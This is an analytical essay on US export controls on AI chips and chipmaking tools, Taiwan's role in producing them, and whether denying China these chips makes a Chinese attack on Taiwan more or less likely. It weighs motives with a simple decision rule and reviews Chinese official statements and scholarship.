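# AI chip export controls and the risk of war over Taiwan

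## Taiwan's chip factories, US export controls and China's claim to the island

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. American companies design most of these chips, but factories in Taiwan produce nearly all of them. The People's Republic of China has claimed Taiwan as its territory since before computer chips were invented, and it has not ruled out taking the island by force. Some analysts think the export controls give Beijing more reason to attack. Others think chips matter little to its plans, or that they help keep the peace.

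### From design to server

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training and running AI models. The industry calls the amount of this processing power "compute".

Nvidia, the American firm that sells most AI chips, and its smaller rival AMD own no chip factories. Their engineers lay out tens of billions of transistors in specialised software, most of it also American, and send the layout to a contract manufacturer, almost always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

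TSMC then makes chips from the layout in a factory called a fab. The process starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of a single layer onto it, and etch away or add material to match the pattern. They repeat this for dozens of layers over roughly three months. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Kumar (2026) notes in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, builds the machines for EUV lithography. AI needs "leading-edge" chips, which are made with the newest processes. Many more countries, including China, can make the older "mature" chips used in most cars, appliances and weapons.

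Packaging firms cut each finished wafer into separate processors and mount each one next to stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from South Korea. TSMC does most of this advanced packaging itself in Taiwan, and has even shipped wafers back there from its newer plants in Arizona. Other companies then build the packaged chips into servers, the cabinets of equipment that fill a data centre. Many of these companies are also Taiwanese, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. Overall, the chips are designed mostly in America and made and packaged mostly in Taiwan, with machines and memory from a handful of other countries.

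Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking is usually given as "90 per cent", without a year or a definition. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, a 2023 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, credits TSMC with around 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips. Kumar, writing three years later, gives "more than 90%" of advanced chips. The most likely source is a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. It found that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips on processes below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the remaining 8 per cent. That figure is seven years old, measures capacity rather than output, and excludes memory chips. The same two bodies put Taiwan's share at 69 per cent for 2022.

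For AI chips alone the share is certainly higher than that, because Nvidia, AMD and most of their competitors order from TSMC. Bloomberg calls it "the vast majority", and no public count is much more exact. Across chips of every kind, Taiwan has about a fifth of world capacity. Kumar and CFR overstate Taiwan's share of all chips. Kumar says TSMC makes more than half of the world's chips, and CFR says Taiwanese companies do 68 per cent of semiconductor manufacturing. Both numbers fit the contract manufacturing market, which excludes chips that firms such as Intel and Samsung make to their own designs.

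### What the chip controls forbid

The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 and has since tightened them, with some reversals. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them, last revised them in November 2026. A seller must apply to BIS for a license before exporting a listed item to China, and BIS refuses licenses for the most powerful items.

The main test for AI chips is "total processing performance", the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. A data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China, and so do some slower chips that pack their performance into a small area.

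Until January 2026, an application for a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China had almost no chance of approval. BIS then began to judge applications for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X case by case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), an applicant must show that the sale takes no capacity away from American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own users, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the product. The chips also pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, and Washington charges a 25 per cent tariff on them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. The ban covers Nvidia's Blackwell family, which followed the H200.

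Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to records in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two of China's biggest internet companies. The tables of approvals, dated 11 May, are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show how many chips were delivered.

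Beijing then restricted imports of the H200 because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), citing Reuters reports, says that by November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting China's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet firms had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Chip denial, meaning that China ends up with fewer or worse advanced chips than it would otherwise buy, is therefore now partly the result of Beijing's own restrictions, though for Blackwell and later chips it still results from US policy.

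The controls on chipmaking machines matter more in the long run, because a country with the right machines could make its own AI chips. American firms may not sell advanced tools to China's leading fabs, and American citizens may not service them. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. Dutch and Japanese limits on less advanced equipment are looser than the American ones, and a bill before the US Senate would force both countries to match the US limits.

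These controls apply to Taiwan's fabs through the "foreign direct product rule". A chip made abroad falls under American law if the fab used certain American technology or equipment, as every leading-edge fab does. TSMC therefore needs Washington's permission to supply a restricted AI chip to a Chinese customer, even when no American company is involved in the sale. A related rule covers Chinese designers who might order through a front company. BIS presumes that an advanced processor from a designer it has not approved is a restricted data-centre chip, unless the fab or packaging firm shows otherwise. The November revision kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach and narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

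The same revision, in force since 19 November, addresses rented computing. Chinese companies had been using American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which controls on physical shipments do not prevent. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop anyone from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Sellers now need a licence for any AI chip, anywhere in the world, that they know will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies headquartered in China. That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a leading AI developer uses. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence.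 BIS also added a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users.

### Taiwan's own curbs

Taiwan itself has so far done very little to enforce the US export controls. In June 2025 it blacklisted Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, so Taiwanese firms need their government's permission to deal with either. But Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that sending Nvidia servers to other Chinese buyers without an American licence was not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to charge people with other offences, such as falsifying paperwork. In August they charged nine people with that offence, including employees of Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro. They accuse the nine of sending 74 servers with Blackwell-generation chips to China through Japan and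 Indonesia (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*).

Taiwan's economy ministry plans to change the law to bring the island's rules into line with the American foreign-product rule, Chuang (2026) reported in November in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*. *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the new controls would cover AI servers and the latest chips, and that smugglers would face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the reason was the commitments Taiwan made to Washington in the trade agreement they signed in February 2026. On 6 December the ministry was still studying the measures and discussing them with companies.

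Taipei has reason to hesitate. The chip and server business has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world, and the main index fell 5.1 per cent on 7 December, the first trading day after Nvidia disclosed that it was re-examining some shipments in Taiwan. Taipei also worries about China's reaction. After the blacklisting of Huawei and SMIC, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson accused Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling" to the United States. If the new law passes, Taiwan's government will join America's in keeping AI chips from Chinese buyers, and Beijing could blame the island directly.

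### China's claim and the American position

Japan ruled Taiwan from 1895 to 1945, when the Republic of China, then the government of all China, took it over. That government lost a civil war to the Communists in 1949 and withdrew to the island. It has governed there ever since, and Taiwan became a democracy in the 1990s. The Communists' People's Republic of China has never ruled Taiwan, but it claims the island as a Chinese province and regards unification as a task left over from the civil war.

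Beijing says it prefers to unify peacefully but refuses to renounce force. Article 8 of its 2005 Anti-Secession Law provides for "non-peaceful means", a phrase broad enough to cover a blockade as well as an invasion, in three cases: separatists actually bring about Taiwan's secession, major events occur that would lead to secession, or the possibilities for peaceful unification run out completely. China's cabinet and its top military body decide on and carry out the measures, then report to the legislature.

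These conditions do not include chips or export controls. That is weaker evidence than it may seem that chips don't affect the risk of war, because the condition about peaceful possibilities has no date or test attached. China's leadership can declare it met at any time, so a government that had decided on war for economic reasons could still cite the law. A formal declaration of independence is the clearest trigger, and CFR judges that China would then almost certainly attack, whatever the economic cost. Short of that, the law leaves China room to weigh timing, gains and losses, and if chips affect the risk of war, they must do so through that calculation.

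China's decision whether to use force also depends on how it expects the United States to respond. The United States switched its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. It "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but does not endorse it. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons, maintains its own capacity to resist force against the island, and treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, as a matter of "grave concern". The Act does not oblige American forces to defend Taiwan.

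Successive presidents have declined to say whether the United States would defend Taiwan, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to deter both sides: Beijing has to consider that an attack could mean war with the United States, and Taipei can't count on American protection if it provokes a war by declaring independence. Joe Biden said four times as president that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials insisted that the policy had not changed. Donald Trump refused to comment when a reporter asked him in February 2025. America's dependence on Taiwanese chips gives it a large stake in the outcome but does not commit it to defending the island.

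### The question

Some people argue that keeping advanced chips from China makes Beijing more likely to blockade or attack Taiwan, because a China cut off from the chips has more to gain from a war, or less to lose. Believers in the "silicon shield" reply that Taiwan's chip industry still protects it, because China needs what the fabs make and other countries would defend the supply. Others reply that captured fabs would be useless to China, since they could not run without American and allied machines, parts and materials. If the controls do raise the risk of war, there is a further question of whether the added danger is large enough to count against them.

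## State the claim: how denying chips could make an attack more likely

People who say that chip controls could provoke a war mean at least four different things. China might attack to get Taiwan's factories, or to stop them from supplying the United States. It might attack because it can no longer buy the Taiwanese chips that a war would have cut off, or because it expects its position to get worse the longer it waits. Evidence against one of these claims often doesn't count against the others, and the controls also have effects that make an attack less likely. A simple decision rule helps to separate these claims and effects.

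### A decision rule

Suppose that China's leaders attack only if they expect to do better by attacking than by waiting. They then attack when

p(N + F) + D − C > S

The left side is the value of attacking and the right side is the value of waiting:

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds, meaning that China ends up in control of Taiwan.
- N is the political value of controlling Taiwan.
- F is the value of the captured fabs.
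- D is the gain from stopping the supply of Taiwanese chips to the United States.
- C is the expected cost of the attack, win or lose, including deaths, sanctions, lost trade and the risk of war with the United States.
- S is what China expects from continued peace, including the chance of unifying without a war and the option of attacking later.

Each term stands for what the leaders believe, which may be wrong. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the rule can't predict a war, but it can show which quantity an argument is about.

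N and F are inside the bracket because China gets them only if it wins, while D is outside because an attack can stop the fabs even if China doesn't win. The technology analyst Ben Thompson points out in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that Chinese missiles could easily destroy Taiwan's chip industry without an invasion.

American military doctrine has a similar structure. *Deterrence Gap* (McKinney and Harris 2024), a US Army War College monograph, quotes a 2006 Pentagon document on three ways to deter an adversary: deny it the benefits of acting, impose costs on it, and convince it that restraint will lead to an acceptable outcome. The first mainly affects p and F, the second C, and the third S. McKinney and Harris think the American debate about Taiwan dwells too much on military threats and neglects what China gets from peace. In a podcast about the monograph, they say Chinese leaders see rising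 "costs of restraint", which means a falling S in the rule.

### How denial could raise the risk

**The capture motive (higher F).** A country that can buy advanced chips, or make its own, gains little by seizing someone else's fabs. Export controls take away the first option and, because they also cover chipmaking machines, delay the second. McKinney and Harris argue that a China unable to make or purchase the chips "may decide to take" them, and that the silicon shield has become a "Silicon Magnet". China would get the chips this way only if the invasion succeeded, the fabs survived it, and China could get them running again.

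**The disruption motive (higher D).** American AI companies depend on Taiwan's fabs. If Chinese companies could buy the same chips, a halt in production would hurt both countries, and China might not gain on the United States. By cutting China's share of the chips, the controls shift more of the damage to the United States. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) makes the fullest case that this could tempt Beijing to disrupt production.

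D is large only if China's leaders think AI will decide who is stronger. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask when a state might go to war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most tasks. The version published by the think tank RAND, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, says a preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think whoever gets it first will stay ahead. Burdette and other RAND researchers later listed preventive war among six ways AI could lead to a major war, but concluded that AI probably won't lead to one.

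**Lost restraint (lower C).** A war would probably stop Taiwan's chip exports, so China has a reason to avoid one as long as it relies on them. Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* that the controls have weakened this reason by pushing China to manage without TSMC. McKinney and Harris make the same point about the threat of losing Taiwanese chips: "Soon, nothing will be left to take away." Pham and Scholten (2026) extend the argument to the whole supply chain in *The Chain of Peace*. They argue that export restrictions force China to replace foreign parts and machines in peacetime, leaving it fewer to lose in a war.

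The bans on selling chips and chipmaking machines can work against each other. The machine ban makes it harder for China to do without Taiwan, but the chip ban reduces what China gets from Taiwan. With both in force, the machine ban does little to keep China dependent on Taiwan for the most advanced chips, because China can't freely buy them there. Thompson would therefore let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and place orders with TSMC, and would tighten the limits on machines.

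**Expecting worse to come (lower S).** C covers the chips China would lose in a war now, and S covers what China expects from peace later. In his trade expectations theory, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue. If Beijing expects the controls to tighten, waiting is worth less to it, even if its current chip supply hasn't changed.

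Slower growth could have the same effect. McKinney and Harris cite a November 2022 estimate by the bank Barclays that the first controls would cut China's annual growth by at least 0.6 per cent of GDP. Chinese leaders have long had reason to think that a war would wreck the country's economic development, and that a richer China would eventually draw Taiwan in. Both are weaker reasons to avoid war if development is stalling anyway. However, the Barclays figure was a forecast of short-term effects, and McKinney and Harris list several other drags on growth, including an ageing population.

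Thompson also argues that China has been able to wait because its military strength relative to Taiwan and the United States has grown each year. But if the United States were about to get AI that mattered on the battlefield, and China were not, Beijing would do better to move against Taiwan "sooner rather than later".

### How denial could lower it

The controls are partly meant to make China's armed forces weaker than they would otherwise be. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) describes their purpose as constraining the military and commercial systems of potential adversaries. Pham and Scholten, who want narrower controls, accept that autonomous weapons and AI-assisted command depend on advanced chips, and that denying China those chips gains time. If that makes an invasion of Taiwan less likely to succeed, it lowers p.

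How much it lowers p is uncertain. Armies need far fewer chips than internet companies do, and McKinney and Harris expect China to keep making limited numbers of fairly advanced chips for military use. Weapons also take years to design and build, so denying China chips today mostly affects the forces it will have in the 2030s. This hardly changes its chance of success this year but lowers its expected chance in ten years' time. A Chinese leader who noticed this would have a reason to attack early, so denying chips can make war more likely in the near term even if it makes war less likely in the long run.

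Hope of regaining access works through S. If Beijing believes that Washington would relax the controls in return for good behaviour, an attack would end that prospect. This is why Pham and Scholten want controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for removal. But the hope restrains China only to the extent that China wants the chips, and Beijing has been restricting imports of the H200, which Washington now licenses.

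### A small example

The numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary. Let p be 0.5 and S be 10. Captured fabs are worthless, so F is 0. Before the control, D is 5 and C is 50. The control raises D to 8, because stopping the fabs would now hurt the United States more than China, and lowers C to 48, because China has less to lose.

| Political value of Taiwan (N) | Value of attacking without the control | Value of attacking with the control | Value of waiting | Decision |
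|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −15 | −10 | 10 | No attack either way |
| 104 | 7 | 12 | 10 | Attack only with the control |
| 160 | 35 | 40 | 10 | Attack either way |

The control adds 5 to the value of attacking in every row, but it changes the decision in only one. It lowers the value of N above which China attacks from 110 to 100. An outsider who doesn't know N should therefore raise the estimated probability of war by the chance that N lies between 100 and 110. Someone who thinks N is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 would add ten percentage points, while someone sure that N is below 90 would add nothing.

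The offsetting effects can be just as strong. Suppose the control also slightly weakens China's forces, so that p falls from 0.5 to 0.48. In the middle row, the value of attacking then drops from 12 to about 9.9, just under the value of waiting, so China does not attack. This small drop in p is enough because p multiplies N, by far the largest number in the sum. A small effect on the military balance could therefore matter more than the motives that get most of the attention.

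### Main motives and marginal ones

The usual reply to this argument is that China doesn't want Taiwan for its chips. In Asia Times, Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, disputes the theory that chips could give Beijing an "additional and decisive incentive" to attack. He argues that China won't accept the risks and losses of a war over an economic or technological issue, but that its leaders would fight if they thought Taiwan was slipping away for good. CFR notes that China's desire for unification is older than the semiconductor industry.

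Both are probably right about the main motive. In the middle row of the table, politics contributes 52 to the value of attacking and the control contributes 5. But the 52 was there before the control and wasn't enough to lead to an attack. Even a small motive can be marginal, meaning that adding or removing it changes the decision. McKinney and Harris made much the same point to critics, including the Chinese government, who had dismissed the idea of an attack for chips. They replied that China's wish to unify is constant, and that they were asking what changes the costs and benefits of acting on it at a given time.

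Roy also concedes that the silicon shield discourages a war for now, and CFR concedes that Taiwan's dominance in chips gives China more to lose by using force. If so, policies that leave China with less to lose must weaken that deterrent, though perhaps only trivially.

These arguments don't show that Beijing is near the threshold, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is. McKinney and Harris think it is getting close. They put the probability of an invasion within ten years at the upper end of a range from 51 to 80 per cent, though only 10 per cent of the specialists in a survey they cite thought an invasion likely. They also say that the loss of China's dependence on Taiwanese chips would matter less if other deterrents were still strong. A reader who thinks those deterrents are holding can accept every causal route above and still expect the controls to make almost no difference.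 The controls would also matter little if Taiwan declared independence, because S would collapse and chips would hardly affect Beijing's decision.

### Two motives, often confused

Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War* quotes Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. He warned that a China with no chips might invade so that "the U.S. doesn't have this huge advantage anymore". That is a motive to disrupt chip production, but the article goes on to describe it as a possible attempt to seize Taiwan's chip factories. People confuse these two motives, even though an attacker would need the factories intact to own them but could deprive the United States just by halting production.

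The confusion matters because the best-known rebuttal, that captured fabs could not run without foreign supplies, deals only with capture. CFR relies on it, and so does Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), which calls the chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion. If the rebuttal is correct, F is close to zero, as in the example, but D does not change, because fabs that stop working when China captures them also stop supplying the United States.

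The remedies differ too. McKinney and Harris say the best way to remove the incentive to seize the fabs is to show that Taiwan can and will destroy them first. That threat would not deter an attacker who wanted the fabs out of action, because carrying it out would achieve the attacker's goal.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a government weighs its options and acts on the result. Its terms can reflect mistaken beliefs, but the rule doesn't explain how those beliefs arise. For example, Chinese commanders might understate to their leaders how hard an invasion would be, or Beijing might mistake a commercial restriction for preparation for war.

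Domestic politics is hard to fit into this argument. McKinney and Harris doubt that the Communist Party would start a war to distract people from a weak economy, because it could buy off its opponents or repress them. They worry more about nationalism. In a 2013 survey they cite, 7 per cent of Chinese respondents supported unifying with Taiwan by force. The figure was 53 per cent in a 2019 telephone poll in nine large cities and 55 per cent in an online survey in 2020 and 2021. Different researchers questioned different samples, so the true rise may be smaller. Public pressure of that kind could still hurt the leaders themselves if they wait, even when waiting suits the country.

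A war can also begin without anyone deciding to start it. McKinney and Harris expect a series of crises before any invasion, and they expect leaders who held back in the first to face pressure to stand firm in the next. A collision between warships could start such a crisis whether or not China can buy Nvidia's chips. But a long dispute over technology might make Chinese and American leaders less willing to believe each other's explanations.

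## Judge how much chips weigh in Beijing's reasons for wanting Taiwan

Chip controls can change the risk of war only slightly if China's leaders want Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips, but they affect a main motive if the leaders want it partly for its factories. In the decision rule, this means comparing N, the political value of controlling Taiwan, with F, the gain from capturing the fabs, and D, the gain from stopping their output. Nobody outside the leadership can put a number on N, but China's official texts, the history of the dispute and Chinese remarks about TSMC allow a rough comparison.

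### The reasons Beijing gives

The Chinese government's fullest account of why it wants Taiwan is a White Paper published in August 2022, which the Washington think tank CSIS reproduces in Chinese and English. A weak China lost Taiwan to Japan in 1895, and the paper treats the half-century of Japanese rule that followed as the epitome of China's humiliation by foreign powers. It calls the continuing separation "a scar left by history". It describes unification as indispensable for "national rejuvenation", the Communist Party's name for making China rich, strong and respected again. On security, it argues that unification would end the risk of another foreign occupation of the island and defeat American efforts to use Taiwan to "contain" China.

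The words "chip", "semiconductor" and "TSMC" do not appear in the document. It comes closest when it promises, as a benefit to the Taiwanese, that their economy will enjoy "steadier and smoother industrial and supply chains" after unification. It puts the mainland's economy at $17.46 trillion in 2021 and Taiwan's at about $790 billion, so absorbing the island would have made China's economy less than 5 per cent bigger.

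The White Paper came out two months before Washington introduced the chip controls, so it can't show how the controls changed Beijing's thinking. Chips were already a source of tension, because American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but ChatGPT had not yet come out.

Other official texts, before and since, give much the same reasons. The Anti-Secession Law of 2005 cites sovereignty and territorial integrity, and treats trade as a way to draw Taiwan closer. In his main speech on Taiwan, in January 2019, Xi Jinping tied unification to rejuvenation and said that the political division could not pass from one generation to the next. The Party called unification "a historic mission and an unshakable commitment" in its November 2021 resolution on its history. Pacific Forum (2022) found no new policy or faster timetable in the resolution, and pointed out that Taiwan came near the end,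 its usual place in such documents.

In March 2025, the Chinese government's annual work report left out "peaceful" before "reunification", and a reporter asked whether China's position had changed. According to Xinhua's *Mainland warns of action if 'Taiwan independence' crosses red line* (2025), Chen Binhua, a spokesperson for the Chinese cabinet's Taiwan Affairs Office, replied that China would act if separatists dared to cross the red line. Although the report's wording had hardened, Chen still named independence as the trigger for action.

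Chips have a large place in China's economic planning. The Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. They discuss Taiwan in a separate passage, about opposing independence and deepening ties across the Strait. When asked about semiconductors and robotics at a press conference on 1 April 2026, the Taiwan Affairs Office did connect the plan with the island's industry, but as an invitation to Taiwanese companies. It said the plan would open "broader space for cross-Strait industrial cooperation", in the translation by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University.

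The Taiwan passages are good evidence that N is large. Chinese officials study them, schoolchildren learn the history in them, and leaders who have repeated the promise for decades would suffer politically at home for letting Taiwan go. But the absence of chips from the passages is poor evidence that F and D are zero. A government that hoped to capture factories would have good reason to keep quiet, since talk of capture would prompt Taiwan to prepare to destroy the factories and would make a national cause look like robbery.

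### A claim older than the chips

The Chinese Communists planned to invade Taiwan years before an engineer at Texas Instruments demonstrated the first integrated circuit in September 1958. In October 1949, they tried and failed to take Kinmen, a small island just off the mainland coast that the Republic of China still held. They shelved their plans to invade Taiwan itself after the United States sent its Seventh Fleet into the Strait in June 1950. They shelled Kinmen in 1954 and again from August 1958.

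China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995, after the island's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States, and again in 1996, before the island's first direct presidential election. TSMC was then less than ten years old and well behind Intel. It took the technological lead only around 2018.

So China was willing to use force over Taiwan long before the island's chips were worth fighting for. How much it wanted Taiwan is harder to infer. In the decision rule, with F and D at zero, a government that doesn't attack must believe that pN − C is no more than S, so N is at most (C + S)/p. With the invented figures from the earlier example, where C is 50 and S is 10, N could be as high as 1,200 if the chance of success is 5 per cent, but no higher than 120 if the chance is 50 per cent.

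In the 1950s China had few landing ships and faced the American fleet, so its restraint then is almost no evidence about N. Its restraint today is better evidence because China is much stronger, though it would also lose more in a war than Mao Zedong's China would have.

Taiwan's political value to the Party has also changed over time. In July 1936, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Taiwan, like Korea, in a struggle for independence from Japan. The White Paper quotes him telling Snow's wife, the journalist Nym Wales, in May 1937 that victory over Japan must include the liberation of Taiwan. Party leaders came to value the island more within a few years for political reasons, and they could also come to value it for technological ones.

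Michael Turton, a columnist in Taiwan, wrote in the Taipei Times (2022) that he could find no country since the Industrial Revolution that had invaded another to get a factory, or had held back from invading because the owner threatened to destroy it. He argued that Germany would have annexed the Czech lands in 1939 even if the Czechs had demolished the Skoda Works, their major arms and engineering firm.

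Skoda supports Turton's argument less clearly than he allows. Germany was short of money and materials for rearmament, and historians of its war economy count Czech weapons and gold among Czechoslovakia's attractions. No factory of the past had TSMC's share of a vital product, either, so the lack of a precedent is limited evidence. But these objections don't refute Turton's main point, that China would want Taiwan "even if TSMC had never existed".

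### What officials say about TSMC

Beijing's best-known remark on the subject came on 23 December 2021, in response to McKinney and Harris's recent proposal that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's fabs. An article on the Taiwan Affairs Office's website said that China's pursuit of unification "is definitely not for TSMC", according to International Business Times' *Taiwan Should Destroy Its Chip Industry To Deter Chinese Invasion*, which does not attribute the words to a named official.

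Beijing would have issued this denial whether or not it was true, so the line is weak evidence, though people often cite it as if it settled the matter. Expensive preparations that made sense only if Beijing planned to run the fabs, such as training large crews on the exact machines and processes that TSMC uses, would be far better evidence that it wants to capture them.

Since then the office's spokespeople have talked about TSMC often, mostly to complain that it is moving to America. In Xinhua's *'Warning of US CHIPS Act's impact on TSMC not alarmist'* (2024), Chen Binhua endorsed an article by three Taiwanese industry figures who feared that American subsidies for factories in the United States would undercut TSMC. *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries* (Xin, 2024) reports that his colleague Zhu Fenglian accused Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) that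 December of using TSMC as a "pledge of allegiance" to the United States.

In February 2025, after American media reported that TSMC was discussing a stake in Intel, Zhu said the DPP was giving the island's chip companies away as "souvenirs". Fortune (2025) reported her claim that people in Taiwan feared TSMC would become the "United States" Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. According to The Edge Malaysia's *China says Taiwan seeks to give away chip industry to US* (2025), Beijing alleged that the DPP was doing this to gain political support in Washington.

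The state newspaper China Daily took up the theme a month later, in a series meant to "address disinformation" from the DPP. In *Hollowing out of TSMC not beneficial for Taiwan*, Zhang and Shi (2025) called TSMC's investment in the United States a "protection fee" that might not buy any protection.

By January 2026, according to press reports, Taipei and Washington were close to a trade agreement under which TSMC would build at least five more plants in Arizona. A journalist asked Zhu about these reports at a briefing translated by Taiwan Security Monitor. A week later another spokesperson, Peng Qing'en, answered a question about TSMC's American investments by saying, in Taiwan Security Monitor's summary, that Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, would stop at nothing, "even to the point of destroying the roots of Taiwan's industry".

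These complaints seem intended more to attack the DPP than to keep the fabs where Beijing expects to inherit them. Many Taiwanese are proud of TSMC and dislike seeing its newest plants go up in Arizona. Spokespeople address the complaints to people in Taiwan and describe the loss as Taiwan's. Beijing also has a strategic reason to welcome the move, since the United States would have less at stake in Taiwan's defence if it had its own advanced fabs. The office complains anyway, which suggests it is thinking about Taiwanese politics first. Beijing may also have an ordinary wish to keep a valuable industry within the territory it claims, but that would hardly be a reason for war.

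### Chen Wenling's speech

The clearest public call to seize the company came from Chen Wenling on 30 May 2022, at a forum held by the Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies at Renmin University in Beijing. Chen was chief economist and, according to eeNews Europe, deputy director of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a research institute that answers to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. Chen's role was senior but carried no authority over the armed forces or Taiwan policy.

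The proposal was conditional. In the translation carried by the Taipei Times (2022), Chen said that China "must recover Taiwan" if America and its allies imposed "destructive sanctions" like those on Russia. In the next sentence, Chen said that China must seize TSMC, "especially in the reconstruction of the industrial chain and supply chain".

Three months earlier, Western governments had frozen about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the international payment messaging system. Chen meant economic warfare on that scale. Export controls on AI chips are far more limited, and no sanctions like those on Russia have followed, so the condition has never been met.

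Some coverage left this out. eeNews Europe reported Chen as calling for China to take control of TSMC "if the US tightens sanctions", a phrase that would cover almost any new export rule. Someone who read only that version would think a Chinese official had threatened war over chip controls.

Chen did show a direct interest in the factories. TweakTown's *Chinese economist* quotes Chen as complaining that TSMC was speeding up its move to America, where it would "build six factories", and saying that China must not let the transfer fully succeed. (TSMC was then building one plant in Arizona, though press reports had mentioned as many as six.) In Chinascope's translation, the rest of the speech is about bringing supply chains under control and finding advantages that would deter China's opponents from cutting it off. The speech presents seizing TSMC as a countermeasure, within a plan for surviving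 being cut off.

The nationalist news site Guancha published the speech on 7 June, and The Japan Times (2022) and other foreign media reported it the same day. The White Paper, which the government issued ten weeks after the speech, doesn't mention the idea. The idea was respectable enough for a well-placed economist to propose in public and a large website to print, but that doesn't show that anyone with power over the decision supported it.

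Yan Xuetong, a prominent expert on international relations at Tsinghua University, was more reassuring than Chen. He wrote in Foreign Affairs in December 2024 that China would spend the next four years reviving its economy rather than setting a timetable for an invasion. The Taiwan Affairs Office called this an academic's personal opinion and said that unification was "non-negotiable" (Taipei Times, 2024). Chen's speech should be treated as personal opinion too. Analysts who quote one of the two as Beijing's view and dismiss the other are choosing evidence to fit their conclusion.

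### Scholars and surveys

Chinese academics can't argue freely about a war over Taiwan, so their published work at best shows what the Party permits them to say. The triggers for war they describe are usually political. In CSIS's *What Can Taiwan Learn from the Evolution of the Russia-Ukraine Situation?*, the deputy director of Xiamen University's Taiwan Research Center argued that Beijing still preferred peaceful unification but that separatists and the United States were "touching the red line drawn by the mainland".

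INDSR (2022), a defence research institute in Taipei, tried to study official language more systematically. It used software to group by topic 726 news items that the Taiwan Affairs Office published from May 2019 to September 2022. It describes Beijing's basic line of opposing independence and promoting unification as unchanged over the period, though Beijing's statements and policies seemed to escalate step by step. Repeating the exercise on statements since 2022 would show whether Beijing now cites chips as a reason for unification, and not only in the complaints about TSMC.

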